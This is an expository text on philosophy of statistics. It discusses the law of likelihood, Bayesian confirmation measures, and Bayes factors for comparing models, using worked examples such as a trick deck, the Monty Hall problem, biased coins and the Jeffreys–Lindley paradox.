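Some philosophers and statisticians avoid choosing among confirmation measures by comparing hypotheses instead of scoring each one separately. On their view, the doctor should ask how strongly the positive test supports H1 over H2, and for that she needs only two likelihoods, 0.8 and 0.6. Philosophers call this relation between one piece of evidence and two hypotheses "favouring" or "contrastive support". In *Favoring, Likelihoodism, and Bayesianism* (2011), Fitelson adds that background knowledge is strictly a fourth term in the relation, and that the relation can hold even if nobody has the evidence or has thought of the hypotheses.

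### Testing a theory against a stated rival

The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks scientists can meaningfully test a theory only against one or more rivals, according to *Critical Notice*, a review of his book on evidence and evolution. One reason is that a theory can make the data very improbable and still be the best supported of those available. Tokhadze gives an example from Sober in which two people both carry a gene variant that only one person in 10,000 has. If they are unrelated, the probability that both carry it is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million. If they are siblings, the probability is about 0.00005, because when one carries it, the other has about an even chance of carrying it too. Anyone who rejected hypotheses just for making the observation improbable would reject both. But the observation is about 5,000 times as probable if the two are siblings, which is strong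 evidence that they are.

Another reason is that it can be hard to say how probable the evidence is if a large theory is false. In *The probabilistic turn*, Sober discusses Arthur Eddington's observation of starlight bending during an eclipse. Physicists could see, without assigning a prior to either theory, that Einstein's general theory of relativity made Eddington's data more probable than Newton's physics did. They could not say how probable the data were if general relativity was false, because its negation covers every alternative, including those that nobody has formulated, and averaging over the alternatives requires a probability for each.

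Sober's *Evidence and Evolution* begins with three questions that the biostatistician Richard Royall separated. After making an observation, a person can ask what to believe, what to do, and how to interpret the observation as evidence about one hypothesis against another. What the doctor should believe depends on her priors, which make H2 the most probable diagnosis, at 0.71. What she should do also depends on the consequences of treating or not treating. If H1 kills quickly and its treatment is harmless, she may reasonably treat it at a probability of 0.19. Royall claims that the answer to the third question depends on neither priors nor consequences.

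His answer to it is the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking named in 1965. E favours H1 over H2 exactly when

P(E|H1) > P(E|H2)

In the law's quantitative form, the likelihood ratio, P(E|H1)/P(E|H2), also measures how strongly E favours H1 over H2. People who accept the law and think priors have no place in judging evidence are called likelihoodists. Besides Royall, the best known is the Cambridge geneticist and statistician A. W. F. Edwards.

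Royall gave these ratios a scale by imagining two urns, one with only white balls and the other half white and half black, and drawing balls from one of them with replacement. Each white ball is twice as probable if the urn is all white, so three in a row give a ratio of 8, which Royall calls fairly strong evidence, and five in a row give 32, which he calls strong. The positive blood test favours H1 over H2 by only 4/3, less than a single white ball does, and eight independent positives would be needed to exceed 8. A single positive favours H1 over H3 by a factor of 8, which is the factor for H1 over H2 (4/3) times the factor for H2 over H3 (6).

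The law is attractive because people with different priors can agree on its verdicts. The doctor and her colleague disagreed at first about the three diagnoses, but they accept the same laboratory records and so must agree that E favours H1 over H2 by a factor of 4/3. Sober suggests that Bayesianism is a philosophy for individuals, who need priors to run their lives, whereas likelihoodism suits science as a public activity. The contrast is not that sharp. *QUOL* ("Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism") points out that people do not always share likelihoods, and that they do share some priors, because those priors encode historical data. The doctor's base rates, for example, are as public as the laboratory's records. Sober himself is a pluralist, and thinks Bayesian methods are right when the priors have an objective basis.

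### The trick deck

Royall discussed an awkward consequence of the law. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack, turns over the top card and finds the ace of diamonds. The probability of this is 1/52 if the pack is normal and 1 if it is a trick pack of 52 aces of diamonds. So the observation favours the trick pack by a factor of 52, which is stronger evidence than five white balls in a row. This seems unfair, since whatever card turned up, someone could propose a trick pack to match.

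Likelihoodists answer that the law concerns evidence, not belief. Sober discusses a milder version, in which the card is an ace and the rival hypothesis is that the pack contains only aces, so the likelihood ratio is 13. He repeats Edwards's reply that our doubts about such a pack come from what we knew before we saw the card. Sober (2012), in *Elliott Sober Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, grants that it is easy to find cases where the evidence favours the less satisfactory hypothesis. He denies that they refute the law, because it is not a rule about which hypothesis to accept or find plausible.

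A calculation with priors supports this reply. Suppose a person gives the normal pack a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among 52 trick packs, one for each card. Drawing the ace of diamonds raises the probability of the pack of aces of diamonds from about 0.0002 to 0.01, because the draw rules out the other 51 trick packs and their probability moves to this one. The probability of the normal pack stays at 0.99. The draw is therefore strong evidence for one particular trick pack over the normal one, but no evidence for "some trick pack" over the normal one. The apparent unfairness comes from confusing these two comparisons.

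In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), the philosopher Deborah Mayo objects to likelihoodists who appeal to prior beliefs to escape the problem of rivals that fit the data perfectly. This is a fair complaint against anyone who denies that priors make sense, but not against Royall's claim that priors belong to a different question. A deeper worry is that someone who invents the rival after seeing the card is certain to find evidence against the normal pack, even when the pack is normal.

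Royall partly answered this by bounding the probability of misleading evidence. If H1 and H2 are fixed before any data are collected and H2 is true, the probability of obtaining evidence that favours H1 by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. Each outcome that favours H1 by at least k is at least k times as probable under H1 as under H2. The total probability of these outcomes under H1 cannot exceed 1, so their total probability under H2 cannot exceed 1/k. If someone names the trick pack before the card is drawn, the probability that a normal pack produces misleading evidence is 1/52, which equals the bound. The bound does not apply when the drawn card prompts the hypothesis.

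Likelihoodist assessments compare how well the evidence supports two hypotheses, but they don't determine which one to believe. Greg Gandenberger argues in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* that there is no good way to use these assessments to guide beliefs or actions without appealing to priors, so likelihoodism cannot replace the rival schools of statistics. Tokhadze argues that when there is no objective basis for priors, a person can still form rational comparative beliefs, of the form "A is more probable than B", without subjective priors. Gandenberger seems to be right, because posterior odds are always prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Anyone who believes H1 more than H2 because the ratio favours H1 is reasoning as if the prior odds were not too heavily against H1, and in the trick pack example they were more than 5,000 to 1 against it.

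### Comparing two degrees of confirmation

Bayesians can define favouring in terms of confirmation, without a separate law. On the natural link that Fitelson states, E favours H1 over H2 exactly when E supports H1 more strongly than it supports H2. A Bayesian then picks a confirmation measure and compares the two hypotheses' scores. With the ratio measure, R, P(E) cancels and the comparison reduces to the law of likelihood. Measures that rank hypotheses differently from R sometimes give a different result.

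The blood test is such a case, since R ranks H1 higher and the other three measures rank H2 higher. For the doctor's colleague, who already thought H1 the most probable diagnosis, all four measures rank H1 higher, because the test raised his credence in H1 and slightly lowered it in H2. So on D, L and Z, the doctor and her colleague must disagree about which diagnosis the test favours, although they agree about everything the laboratory recorded.

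The reason is the third diagnosis, H3. The positive result lowers the doctor's credence in H3 by about 0.30, and most of that (0.21) goes to H2, which was already the leading alternative. D, L and Z reflect this transfer, but the law does not. Suppose the doctor considers only patients who have either H1 or H2. Before the test, the probability of H1 among them is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. After a positive result it is 80/380, or 0.21, and the probability of H2 has fallen from 0.83 to 0.79. On that supposition the test confirms H1 and disconfirms H2, and every relevance measure must give this result.

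This holds for any two hypotheses that exclude each other. If we assume that one of them is true, E raises the probability of H1 exactly when H1 has the higher likelihood, whatever the priors, as long as neither is 0. The doctor can therefore use the law of likelihood to find which of two diagnoses the test favors over the other, and the measures D, L and Z to find which has gained more when all three diagnoses are considered.

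Anyone who accepts the law must also accept Milne's condition that evidence confirms two hypotheses equally if both give it the same probability. Steel examines another argument for this condition, which begins from the odds form of Bayes's theorem. Evidence can change the odds between two hypotheses only through their likelihoods, and any difference in their priors came from earlier information, so the priors should not affect how this evidence bears on them. Steel does not think a Bayesian has to accept this argument, because it shows that the odds between the two hypotheses stay the same, and it does not follow that each has gained the same amount of support.

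### Spades, aces and black cards

Fitelson gives a counterexample to the law in which a dealer draws one card at random from a standard pack. The evidence E is that the card is a spade, H1 is that it is the ace of spades, and H2 is that it is black.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of "spade" | Posterior | D | R | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace of spades | 0.02 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 4 | 4.25 | 0.06 |
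| Black | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | infinite | 1 |

Under the law of likelihood, learning that a card is a spade favours "ace of spades" over "black" by a factor of 2. Yet the same information proves that the card is black and leaves only a 1 in 13 chance that it is the ace of spades. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Sober's *Evidence and Evolution* uses this example against his assumption that both Bayesians and likelihoodists can accept the law.

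The reply that worked for the trick pack does not work as well here. In that case the doubts about the favoured hypothesis came from earlier knowledge, but here the evidence itself makes it certain that the card is black, when "black" had only an even chance before the draw. A likelihoodist who still says that this certainty belongs to the question about belief has to explain why a proof should count for less than a fourfold rise in probability to 0.08.

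Many likelihoodists would restrict the law to hypotheses that exclude each other, on the grounds that "ace of spades" and "black" are not rivals. The restriction is natural, because someone who asks whether the evidence supports one theory rather than another usually assumes that both cannot be true. It removes Fitelson's example but not the disagreement behind it. If H2 is changed to "a black card other than the ace of spades", the hypotheses exclude each other, and the likelihood of "spade" is 1 for the ace of spades and 12/25, or 0.48, for the new H2. The law still favors the ace, by a factor of about 2.1. But the evidence raises the probability of the new H2 from 0.48 to 0.92, and the new H2 scores higher than the ace on all three measures, by 0.44 to 0.06 on D, 13 to 4.25 on L and 0.85 to 0.06 on Z.

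The likelihoodist does better in this version. The evidence no longer proves H2, and if we suppose that the card is black, learning that it is a spade doubles the probability of the ace (from 1/26 to 1/13) and lowers the combined probability of the other black cards. We can reasonably call that evidence for the ace over the rest. The restriction helps, but it does so by confining the law to cases where it agrees with probability-raising on the supposition that one of the two hypotheses is true.

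The philosopher Stephen Leeds also argued against the law from an example about aces. In a case of this kind, two mutually exclusive hypotheses can both entail the evidence. Let E be that the card drawn is an ace, H1 that it is the ace of hearts, and H2 that it is one of the other three aces. Both likelihoods are 1, so by the law E favours neither hypothesis. But the probability of H1 rises from 0.02 to 0.25, while that of H2 rises from 0.06 to 0.75, and L is 17 for H1 and 49 for H2. Someone who thinks that E supports H2 more will count this against the law, but the objection seems weak. H2 was three times as probable as H1 before the draw and still is, so it gained more credence only because it had more to begin with.

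Sober also answers counterexamples by treating the law as a stipulation. He admits that it fails as an account of how people use the word "favour". A weather forecaster who says that present conditions favour snow tomorrow means that snow is more probable than no snow, which is a comparison of posteriors. On Sober's view, likelihoodists use the word to mark the special role of the likelihood ratio, which is the only route by which new evidence can change the odds between two hypotheses. Examples of ordinary usage cannot refute the law if it is a stipulation, but stipulating it does not show that the ratio should count as evidential support, which is what Royall and the Bayesians disagreed about.

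### The likelihoods of the negations

Bayesians who reject the law can still accept a weaker principle. The weak law of likelihood applies when one hypothesis does better than another on two counts. In the version that Festa and Cevolani (2017), in *Unfolding the Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, discuss, E confirms H1 more than H2 if

P(E|H1) > P(E|H2) and P(E|not-H1) < P(E|not-H2)

So the weak law favors H1 over H2 only if E is more probable when H1 is true than when H2 is true, and less probable when H1 is false than when H2 is false. In the spade example, "ace of spades" has a higher likelihood than "black", but a spade is also more probable if the card is not the ace of spades (12/51) than if it is not black (0), so the weak law gives no verdict.

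The weak law also does not apply to the doctor's comparison of H1 with H2. A positive test is more probable given H1 than given H2, but it is also more probable given not-H1 (0.38) than given not-H2 (0.24). With her colleague's priors, the probabilities given not-H1 and not-H2 are 0.35 and 0.63, so both comparisons favor H1. The weak law then applies and gives the same result as all four measures.

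If two hypotheses have equal priors, the one with the higher likelihood always has the lower likelihood for its negation, because both pairs must average to the same P(E). If E raises the probability of one hypothesis and lowers that of the other, the weak law always applies, since the likelihoods lie on opposite sides of P(E) and so do those of the negations. The law and its rivals can therefore disagree only when the hypotheses have different priors and E moves the probabilities of both in the same direction, as the positive test does with H1 and H2.

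The measures treat unequal priors differently. Suppose two hypotheses give E the same probability, which is higher than P(E). On R they get equal support, but on D, L and Z the one with the higher prior gets more. Festa and Cevolani call principles that favour the more probable hypothesis in this way Matthew principles, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. The reversed version, on which the less probable hypothesis gains more from an equal success, has what they describe as a Popperian flavour, since it rewards bold hypotheses.

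Many Bayesians have treated the weak law as a minimum requirement for any measure of confirmation. Joyce considered it integral to any account that deserves to be called Bayesian. Festa and Cevolani dispute this by showing that some measures violate the weak law but still meet the basic conditions for a relevance measure. One of these conditions is that, for a given hypothesis, evidence that yields a higher posterior gets a higher score.

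Their main example starts from the idea that to confirm a hypothesis is to make it less improbable. If the improbability of H is 1/P(H), the degree of confirmation is the amount by which this number falls:

ND = 1/P(H) − 1/P(H|E)

The letters ND stand for "normalized difference", because the formula equals D divided by P(H) × P(H|E). The violation appears if we exchange the base rates of the doctor's first two diagnoses, so that H1 has a prior of 0.5 and H2 a prior of 0.1, and leave the rest as it was. P(E) is now 0.5, and the posteriors of H1 and H2 are 0.8 and 0.12. H1 has a higher likelihood than H2 (0.8 against 0.6), and its negation has a lower likelihood than the negation of H2 (0.20 against 0.49). D, R, L and Z all put H1 first. But the improbability of H1 falls by only 0.75, from 2 to 1.25, while that of H2 falls by 1.67, from 10 to 8.33, so the test supports H2 more according to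 ND.

Festa and Cevolani answer the complaint that this is absurd by pointing out that intuitions have been an unreliable guide in the long debate about measures. They add that people who find the weak law obvious must still choose between two similar conditions. The first says that if the negations of two hypotheses have equal likelihoods, the hypothesis with the higher likelihood is better confirmed. The second says that if the hypotheses themselves have equal likelihoods, the one whose negation has the lower likelihood is better confirmed. R violates the second condition, and Haim Gaifman's measure, P(not-H)/P(not-H|E), violates the first. Gaifman's measure equals P(E)/P(E|not-H), so on the same evidence it ranks hypotheses only by the likelihoods of their negations, whereas R ranks them only by their own likelihoods. On the blood test, Gaifman's measure gives 1.11 for H1 and 1.75 for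 H2.

Their result shows that the weak law is an extra assumption, but it does less to recommend ND. A test that raises H1 from 0.5 to 0.8 and H2 from 0.10 to 0.12 has plainly done more for H1 in any sense a doctor would care about. ND reverses this ranking only because a small change in a small probability greatly changes its reciprocal.

### Monty Hall with unequal priors

The Monty Hall problem shows how far the law and the measures can diverge. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The contestant picks door 3, and the host, who knows where the prize is, must then open a door that is neither the contestant's choice nor the winning one. He opens door 1. The usual question is whether the contestant should switch to door 2.

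Let E be that the host opens door 1. If the prize is behind door 1, he cannot open it, so the likelihood is 0. If it is behind door 2, he has no other choice, and the likelihood is 1. If it is behind door 3, he can open either of the others, and the standard assumption is that he does so with equal probability, which gives 1/2. With equal priors,

P(E) = (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

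The posterior of door 2 is (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3, and that of door 3 is (1/6)/(1/2), or 1/3, so the contestant should switch. The host's action raised the probability of door 2 and left that of door 3 unchanged, so it favours door 2 under the law and all four measures.

Now suppose the contestant has inside information about the show and begins with a credence of 0.80 in door 1, 0.02 in door 2 and 0.18 in door 3. She picks door 3 anyway, perhaps by mistake. In a thousand such games, the prize is behind door 1 in 800, and the host then opens door 2. In 20 it is behind door 2, and he opens door 1. In 180 it is behind door 3, and he opens door 1 in half of these, or 90. So he opens door 1 in 110 games, and the prize is behind door 3 in 90 of them.

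| Priors | Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of E | Posterior | D | R | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Door 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Equal | Door 3 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unequal | Door 2 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 0.17 |
| Unequal | Door 3 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 4.5 | 20.5 | 0.78 |

The likelihoods have not changed, so by the law the host's action still favours door 2 over door 3 by a factor of 2. But door 3 now scores higher on D, L and Z. The weak law does not apply, because the negation of door 2 makes E more probable (0.092) than the negation of door 3 does (0.024). The host has eliminated the favourite, and most of its probability has gone to door 3, which was initially nine times as probable as door 2.

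The contestant should stay with door 3, and a likelihoodist can agree, because that is a question about belief and action. The disagreement is about whether the host's action was better evidence for door 3. Under L, small changes in the priors can reverse the answer. If p2 and p3 are the priors of the two doors, L is higher for door 2 exactly when p2(1 − p2) is more than a quarter of p3(1 − p3). Here the two sides are 0.020 and 0.037, so L is higher for door 3. If the contestant had begun with 0.04 for door 2 and 0.78 for door 1, they would have been 0.038 and 0.037, and L would have been higher for door 2, in agreement with the law of likelihood. D would still have been higher for door 3.

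This complicates an argument in Bradley and Fitelson's *Monty Hall, Doomsday and confirmation* (2003) that the question about evidence is easier than the question about belief. The standard solution needs equal priors and a host who opens either free door with equal probability. To show that the host's action favours door 2, Bradley and Fitelson assumed only that he might not have opened door 1 if the prize was behind door 3. They concluded that even people who reject the standard solution should agree that the host gives better evidence for the door that the contestant did not choose. But they say that they measure confirmation by R. On D, L or Z, the conclusion depends on the priors, and the contestant with inside information can reject it.

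Bradley and Fitelson treated the Doomsday Argument, which draws conclusions about how long humanity will last from a person's place in the order of births, in the same way. In their miniature version, the universe will contain one, two or three people, and you learn that you are the second. The probability of being second is 1/2 if the total is two and 1/3 if it is three. With equal priors, the posteriors are 0.6 for a total of two and 0.4 for three. By the law, your birth rank favours the smaller total by 3 to 2 without any priors. It would still favour the smaller total without these exact fractions, as long as any given rank becomes less probable as the total grows. Sober has argued that this weaker assumption also has implausible empirical consequences, so the argument is open to dispute even without priors.

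### What a likelihoodist can keep

In 2007 Fitelson used cases like these to pose a dilemma for likelihoodists. If they keep the full law, they must accept that learning that a card is a spade favours "ace of spades" over "black". If they retreat to the weak law, they avoid this result but must compare P(E|not-H1) with P(E|not-H2). Sober and others left these likelihoods of catch-all hypotheses out of their theory because they saw no objective way to assign them. On this diagnosis, the two schools disagree less about whether priors are legitimate than about whether the likelihoods of the negations affect which hypothesis the evidence favours.

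Fitelson then proposed a middle way. The weak law needs only comparisons, so a person can sometimes apply it without putting a number on any prior. If both comparisons favour the same hypothesis, E favours it too, but if they conflict, the law doesn't settle which hypothesis E favours. A critic might also suspect that the comparisons still depend on priors, since the likelihood of a negation is an average weighted by priors.

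The blood test shows that this suspicion is only partly justified. Because an average must lie between the smallest and largest numbers that go into it, the probability of a positive test is between 0.1 and 0.6 given not-H1, and between 0.6 and 0.8 given not-H3, whatever the priors, as long as none is 0. H1 has a higher likelihood than H3, and not-H1 has a lower likelihood than not-H3. Someone with no idea how common the diseases are can therefore say that the test favours H1 over H3, and any Bayesian who accepts the weak law must agree. For not-H1 and not-H2, the ranges are 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.8. These overlap, so the verdict on H1 against H2 depends on the priors, which is why the doctor and her colleague could disagree. The calculation assumes that the three diagnoses are the only possibilities. With an unlisted fourth, the ranges could be much wider.

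In *Contrastive Confirmation*, Jake Chandler (2013) compares four probabilistic accounts of contrastive support and concludes that the law of likelihood is the best of them. The calculation for patients with H1 or H2 counts in favour of this conclusion. Someone who asks whether the evidence supports H1 rather than H2 has normally assumed that one of the two is true, and for exclusive hypotheses the law gives the same verdict as probability-raising under that assumption. The law is harder to defend for hypotheses that overlap, where asking "which of the two?" makes little sense.

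Bayesians can use contrastive and non-contrastive notions of confirmation together. Fitelson (2013), in *Contrastive Bayesianism*, describes Bayesianism as a framework well suited to making both kinds of concept precise, and he follows the issue through philosophy of science, epistemology and cognitive science. The doctor can use both kinds. If another test has already excluded H3, the ratio of 4/3 is all the evidence the positive result gives for choosing between H1 and H2, and she can give that number to a colleague whose priors she does not know. While H3 is still possible, a report that the test "favours H1 over H2" would be true by the law of likelihood, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that the result supports H1 most.

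## Comparing models with adjustable parameters

Each of the doctor's three diagnoses gives the positive test a definite probability, but many scientific hypotheses don't give one to the evidence used to test them. "This coin is biased" covers every chance of heads except 1/2, and "the wind in a storm strengthens steadily as the air pressure falls" covers every possible rate of strengthening. Statisticians call such a family of hypotheses a model, and the quantity that varies within it a parameter.

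Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, gets 60 heads, and wonders whether this supports "the coin is fair" or "the coin has some bias or other". Let b be the coin's chance of landing heads. If the tosses are independent, any particular value of b gives the result a definite probability:

P(60 heads|b) = C × b^60 × (1 − b)^40

Here C is the number of different orders in which 60 heads and 40 tails can fall.

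| Value of b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 60 heads | 0.00002 | 0.011 | 0.049 | 0.081 | 0.047 | 0.008 | 0.000002 |

The fair coin has a single likelihood, 0.011. The biased-coin model's likelihood depends on the value of b, so we cannot yet use the law of likelihood to compare the two.

Representing the model by its best-fitting member gives it an unfair advantage, because that member is chosen after the tosses. A trick pack proposed after seeing the card has the same advantage. With b = 0.6, the result is about 7.5 times as probable as with a fair coin. But unless the coin lands heads exactly 50 times, some value of b always fits better than 0.5, so the flexible model could never lose by this method.

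### Averaging over the parameter

The probability axioms require an average instead. The doctor used one when she weighted the likelihoods of H1 and H3 by their priors to get the probability of a positive test given not-H2. We can do the same for a coin model. If the model allowed only 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 as the probability of heads, with a prior of 1/3 each, it would give 60 heads a probability of (0.00002 + 0.081 + 0.000002)/3, or 0.027, which is 2.5 times the probability of 60 heads with a fair coin.

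When the parameter can take any value in a range, an integral replaces the sum. The prior becomes a density p(b|M), which describes how model M spreads its probability over the values of b:

P(E|M) = ∫ P(E|b) × p(b|M) db

The result is the model's marginal likelihood. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, which takes the place of the likelihood ratio in the odds form of Bayes's theorem:

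P(M1|E) / P(M2|E) = [P(M1) / P(M2)] × [P(E|M1) / P(E|M2)]

The Bayes factor depends on the prior density p(b|M1), which is part of the model, but not on P(M1), the prior probability of the model as a whole. So two people who disagree about how common biased coins are will get the same Bayes factor if they agree about how large the bias would be in a biased coin.

Suppose the biased-coin model treats all values of b from 0 to 1 as equally probable. Every number of heads from 0 to 100 is then equally probable, so the model gives 60 heads a probability of 1/101, or 0.0099. The fair coin gives it 0.0108. The Bayes factor is about 1.1 in favour of the fair coin, although the best-fitting bias makes 60 heads 7.5 times as probable as the fair coin does.

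The flexible model does worse because it has to spread its probability over many more results. The fair coin puts 96% of its probability on results from 40 to 60 heads, and the flexible model puts only 21% there. A result in that range therefore favours the fair coin, and a result outside it favours the flexible model. Sixty-one heads would favour the flexible model by a factor of 1.4, and 70 heads by a factor of more than 400.

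The average also explains this result. Only values of b between 0.5 and about 0.695, a fifth of the range, make 60 heads more probable than a fair coin does, and the rest of the range lowers the average. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, reports that the physicist E. T. Jaynes saw this effect as the mathematical form of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. A theory that fits the data only when its parameters are finely tuned has a low marginal likelihood, even if its best fit is as good as that of a more direct theory.

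The penalty applies to predictions that turned out badly, not to the number of parameters. Adding a parameter that makes no difference to the probability of the data leaves the average unchanged.

An average also cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so sixty heads cannot favour any biased-coin model over the fair coin by more than 7.5 to 1, whatever its prior for b. Etz points out in *Understanding Bayes* that any given p-value likewise has a maximum possible Bayes factor, and that researchers are often surprised at how low it is.

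### How much the prior for the parameter matters

Different priors for b can reverse the result for the same 60 heads.

| Prior for b | Marginal likelihood | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.010 | 1.1 for the fair coin |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0.019 | 1.8 for bias |
| Uniform from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.025 | 2.3 for bias |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.048 | 4.4 for bias |

The last prior would suit someone who had felt the coin and found it slightly weighted towards heads. Nearly every value it allows gives the 60 heads a higher probability than 0.5 does, so the average probability is higher too. But a person who chose this range after seeing the 60 heads would be repeating, in a milder form, the trick of picking the best-fitting value.

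The problem of priors is more persistent here than in the general case. When the doctor and her colleague disagreed about how common the diseases were, enough evidence made both nearly certain of the same diagnosis. Two people with different priors for a parameter will also end up with Bayes factors that favor the same hypothesis, but the ratio between those factors does not shrink. If the true value of b lies between 0.4 and 0.6, someone with a uniform prior on that range will end up with a Bayes factor for bias five times as large as that of someone with a uniform prior from 0 to 1, however many tosses they watch.

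A vague prior for a parameter is usually harmless if the aim is only to estimate it. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 units in a trial, with a standard error of 1. If the prior for the true effect is uniform from −10 to 10, the posterior is centred on 2 and has a standard deviation of about 1. Widening the prior to −1,000 to 1,000 leaves this estimate practically unchanged. But the Bayes factor in favour of "no effect" rises from 1.08 to 108, because the model that allows an effect now puts almost all its probability on effects far from the one observed. As the range grows without limit, so does the Bayes factor in favour of "no effect", whatever the data. The statistician Maurice Bartlett pointed out this "silly answer" in 1957. A prior chosen just for being vague is therefore unsuitable for calculating a Bayes factor.

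Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015), in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*, defend the Bayes factor's sensitivity to the prior. They imagine two teams who test whether men and women differ in working memory. Both teams compare "no difference" with a model that allows one. Team A's prior spreads smoothly around zero, while Team B's has two humps because its members expect any real difference to be moderate. If the observed difference is 0.2 standard deviations, the Bayes factor for "no difference" is 3.0 for Team A and 4.0 for Team B.

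Morey and colleagues reply that the teams have asked different questions and should get different answers. The prior affects the Bayes factor only by changing what a model predicts. Without a prior, "there is some difference" predicts nothing in particular, so no data could count for or against it. A scientist who wants to test the claim must therefore first say what she would expect to see if it were true. This is right, but it doesn't help a scientist who has no good reason to prefer one team's expectations to the other's. She can at least calculate the Bayes factor for several reasonable priors and report how much it varies.

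### Large samples and significance tests

A significance test uses no prior for b. It calculates the p-value, the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as far from the expected one as the result observed, and rejects fairness if the p-value is below some limit, usually 5%. With 5,100 heads in 10,000 tosses, the p-value is just under 0.05, so the test rejects fairness. But the probability of exactly 5,100 heads is 0.00108 if the coin is fair and 1/10,001 under the model with a uniform prior, so the Bayes factor is 10.8 in favour of the fair coin.

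This is an example of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, which arises when the sample grows while the result stays the same number of standard deviations from the expected value. Every result in the next table is two standard deviations above an even split.

| Tosses | Heads | Best-fitting bias against fair coin | Fair coin against uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
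| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 7.4 | 108 |

For large samples, the Bayes factor for the fair coin is approximately

√(2n/π) × e^(−z²/2)

where n is the number of tosses and z is the distance from an even split in standard deviations. The second term depends only on z, as a p-value does, but the first grows with the square root of n. The values of b that outperform the fair coin run from 0.5 to 0.695 in the first row, to 0.52 in the second and to 0.502 in the third. The flexible model gives them less and less of its prior.

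The British statistician Dennis Lindley described the conflict in 1957, and people often credit him with finding it. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, trace it to the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who developed the Bayes factor as a method of testing. Jeffreys derived the square-root term in 1935 and returned to it in many later papers. He thought any sensible measure of evidence had to depend on the sample size as well as the number of standard errors.

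He also thought that outright conflict would be very rare in practice. Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, disagrees, because modern data sets often contain millions of observations. Lovric calculates how many observations are needed before a result just significant at 5% leaves the tested hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.95, starting from even odds. The answer is 16,816 with one standard prior for the mean of a normally distributed quantity, and about 26,000 tosses for the coin with a uniform prior.

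Cook (2015), in *Bayes factors vs p values*, describes a study of extrasensory perception in which a person tried to influence a machine that produced random ones and zeros. Of 104,490,000 digits, 52,263,471 were ones, or 50.018%. The p-value is 0.0003, which most researchers would take as very strong evidence of an influence. But the Bayes factor is 18.7 in favour of no influence, using a prior on b, the probability of a one, that gives somewhat more weight to values near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does.

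Neither method is simply mistaken, because they compare the fair coin with different things. The significance test correctly shows that some small bias fits the data better than no bias, and the Bayes factor with the wide prior correctly shows that the data are a poor fit for "the coin could have any bias at all". But nobody who believed in a tiny psychic influence would have expected the machine to produce 5% ones, so a prior that allows for this represents their claim poorly. Likewise, someone who thinks that coins are at most slightly biased might use a uniform prior from 0.5 to 0.52. The 5,100 heads then favour bias by a factor of 4.4, as the 60 heads did with a range from 0.5 to 0.7.

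According to Error Statistics' *Souvenir From the NISS Stat Debate for Users of Bayes Factors* (2020), the Bayesian statistician Jim Berger recommends these Bayes factors only where there are grounds for giving a substantial prior probability to one exact value, such as b = 0.5. There are arguably such grounds for "This person has no psychic influence", but usually not for "This drug has exactly the same effect as that one".

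Lovric proposes replacing the exact value with an interval, so that any coin with b between, say, 0.49 and 0.51 counts as fair. The conflict disappears if the significance tester also changes her question to whether the data show that b lies inside the interval. With 501,000 heads in a million tosses, both methods put the coin inside it. But Wagenmakers and Ly show that if the tester still tests the exact value, Bayes factors and p-values conflict even when the Bayesian replaces that value with a narrow spread around it. Bayesian Spectacles' *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* explains that the support for the narrow hypothesis then has an upper limit, though the conflict remains.

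### Sunrises and universal laws

Laplace's calculation about sunrises gave a probability of 0 to the law that the sun always rises, because a uniform prior gives no weight to any single value. We can instead compare the law, as a model that sets the chance of a sunrise, b, at exactly 1, with a model that puts a uniform prior on b. The probability of n sunrises in a row is 1 under the law and ∫ b^n db from 0 to 1, or 1/(n + 1), under the uniform model. The Bayes factor for the law is therefore n + 1, as Costa also notes, and a single failure reduces it to 0.

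Taking the sunrises one at a time gives the same number. Under the uniform model, the first sunrise has a probability of 1/2, so it favours the law by a factor of 2. Updating the model on that sunrise raises the probability of the second to 2/3, for a factor of 3/2. The next factors are 4/3 and 5/4, and the product of the first n is n + 1. Going back to the original uniform prior every morning would wrongly give a factor of 2 each time and 2^n in total.

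Bayesian Spectacles' *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* defends sensitivity to priors on the ground that a Bayes factor is the same whether a person analyses the data all at once or in batches. The Bayes factor has this property only because it responds to how earlier data have changed the prior for the next batch. Methods that reduce the sensitivity no longer give the same result both ways.

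A factor of n + 1 may still be weak evidence for a law. Someone who gave the law prior odds of one to a million would need about a million sunrises to reach even odds. The choice of rival also matters, and the flexible model that is easiest to beat is often one that nobody believed. If the rival model restricts the chance of a sunrise to between 0.9 and 1, nine sunrises favour the law by a factor of only 1.5, compared with 10 against the uniform model. After 99 sunrises, the factors are 10 and 100.

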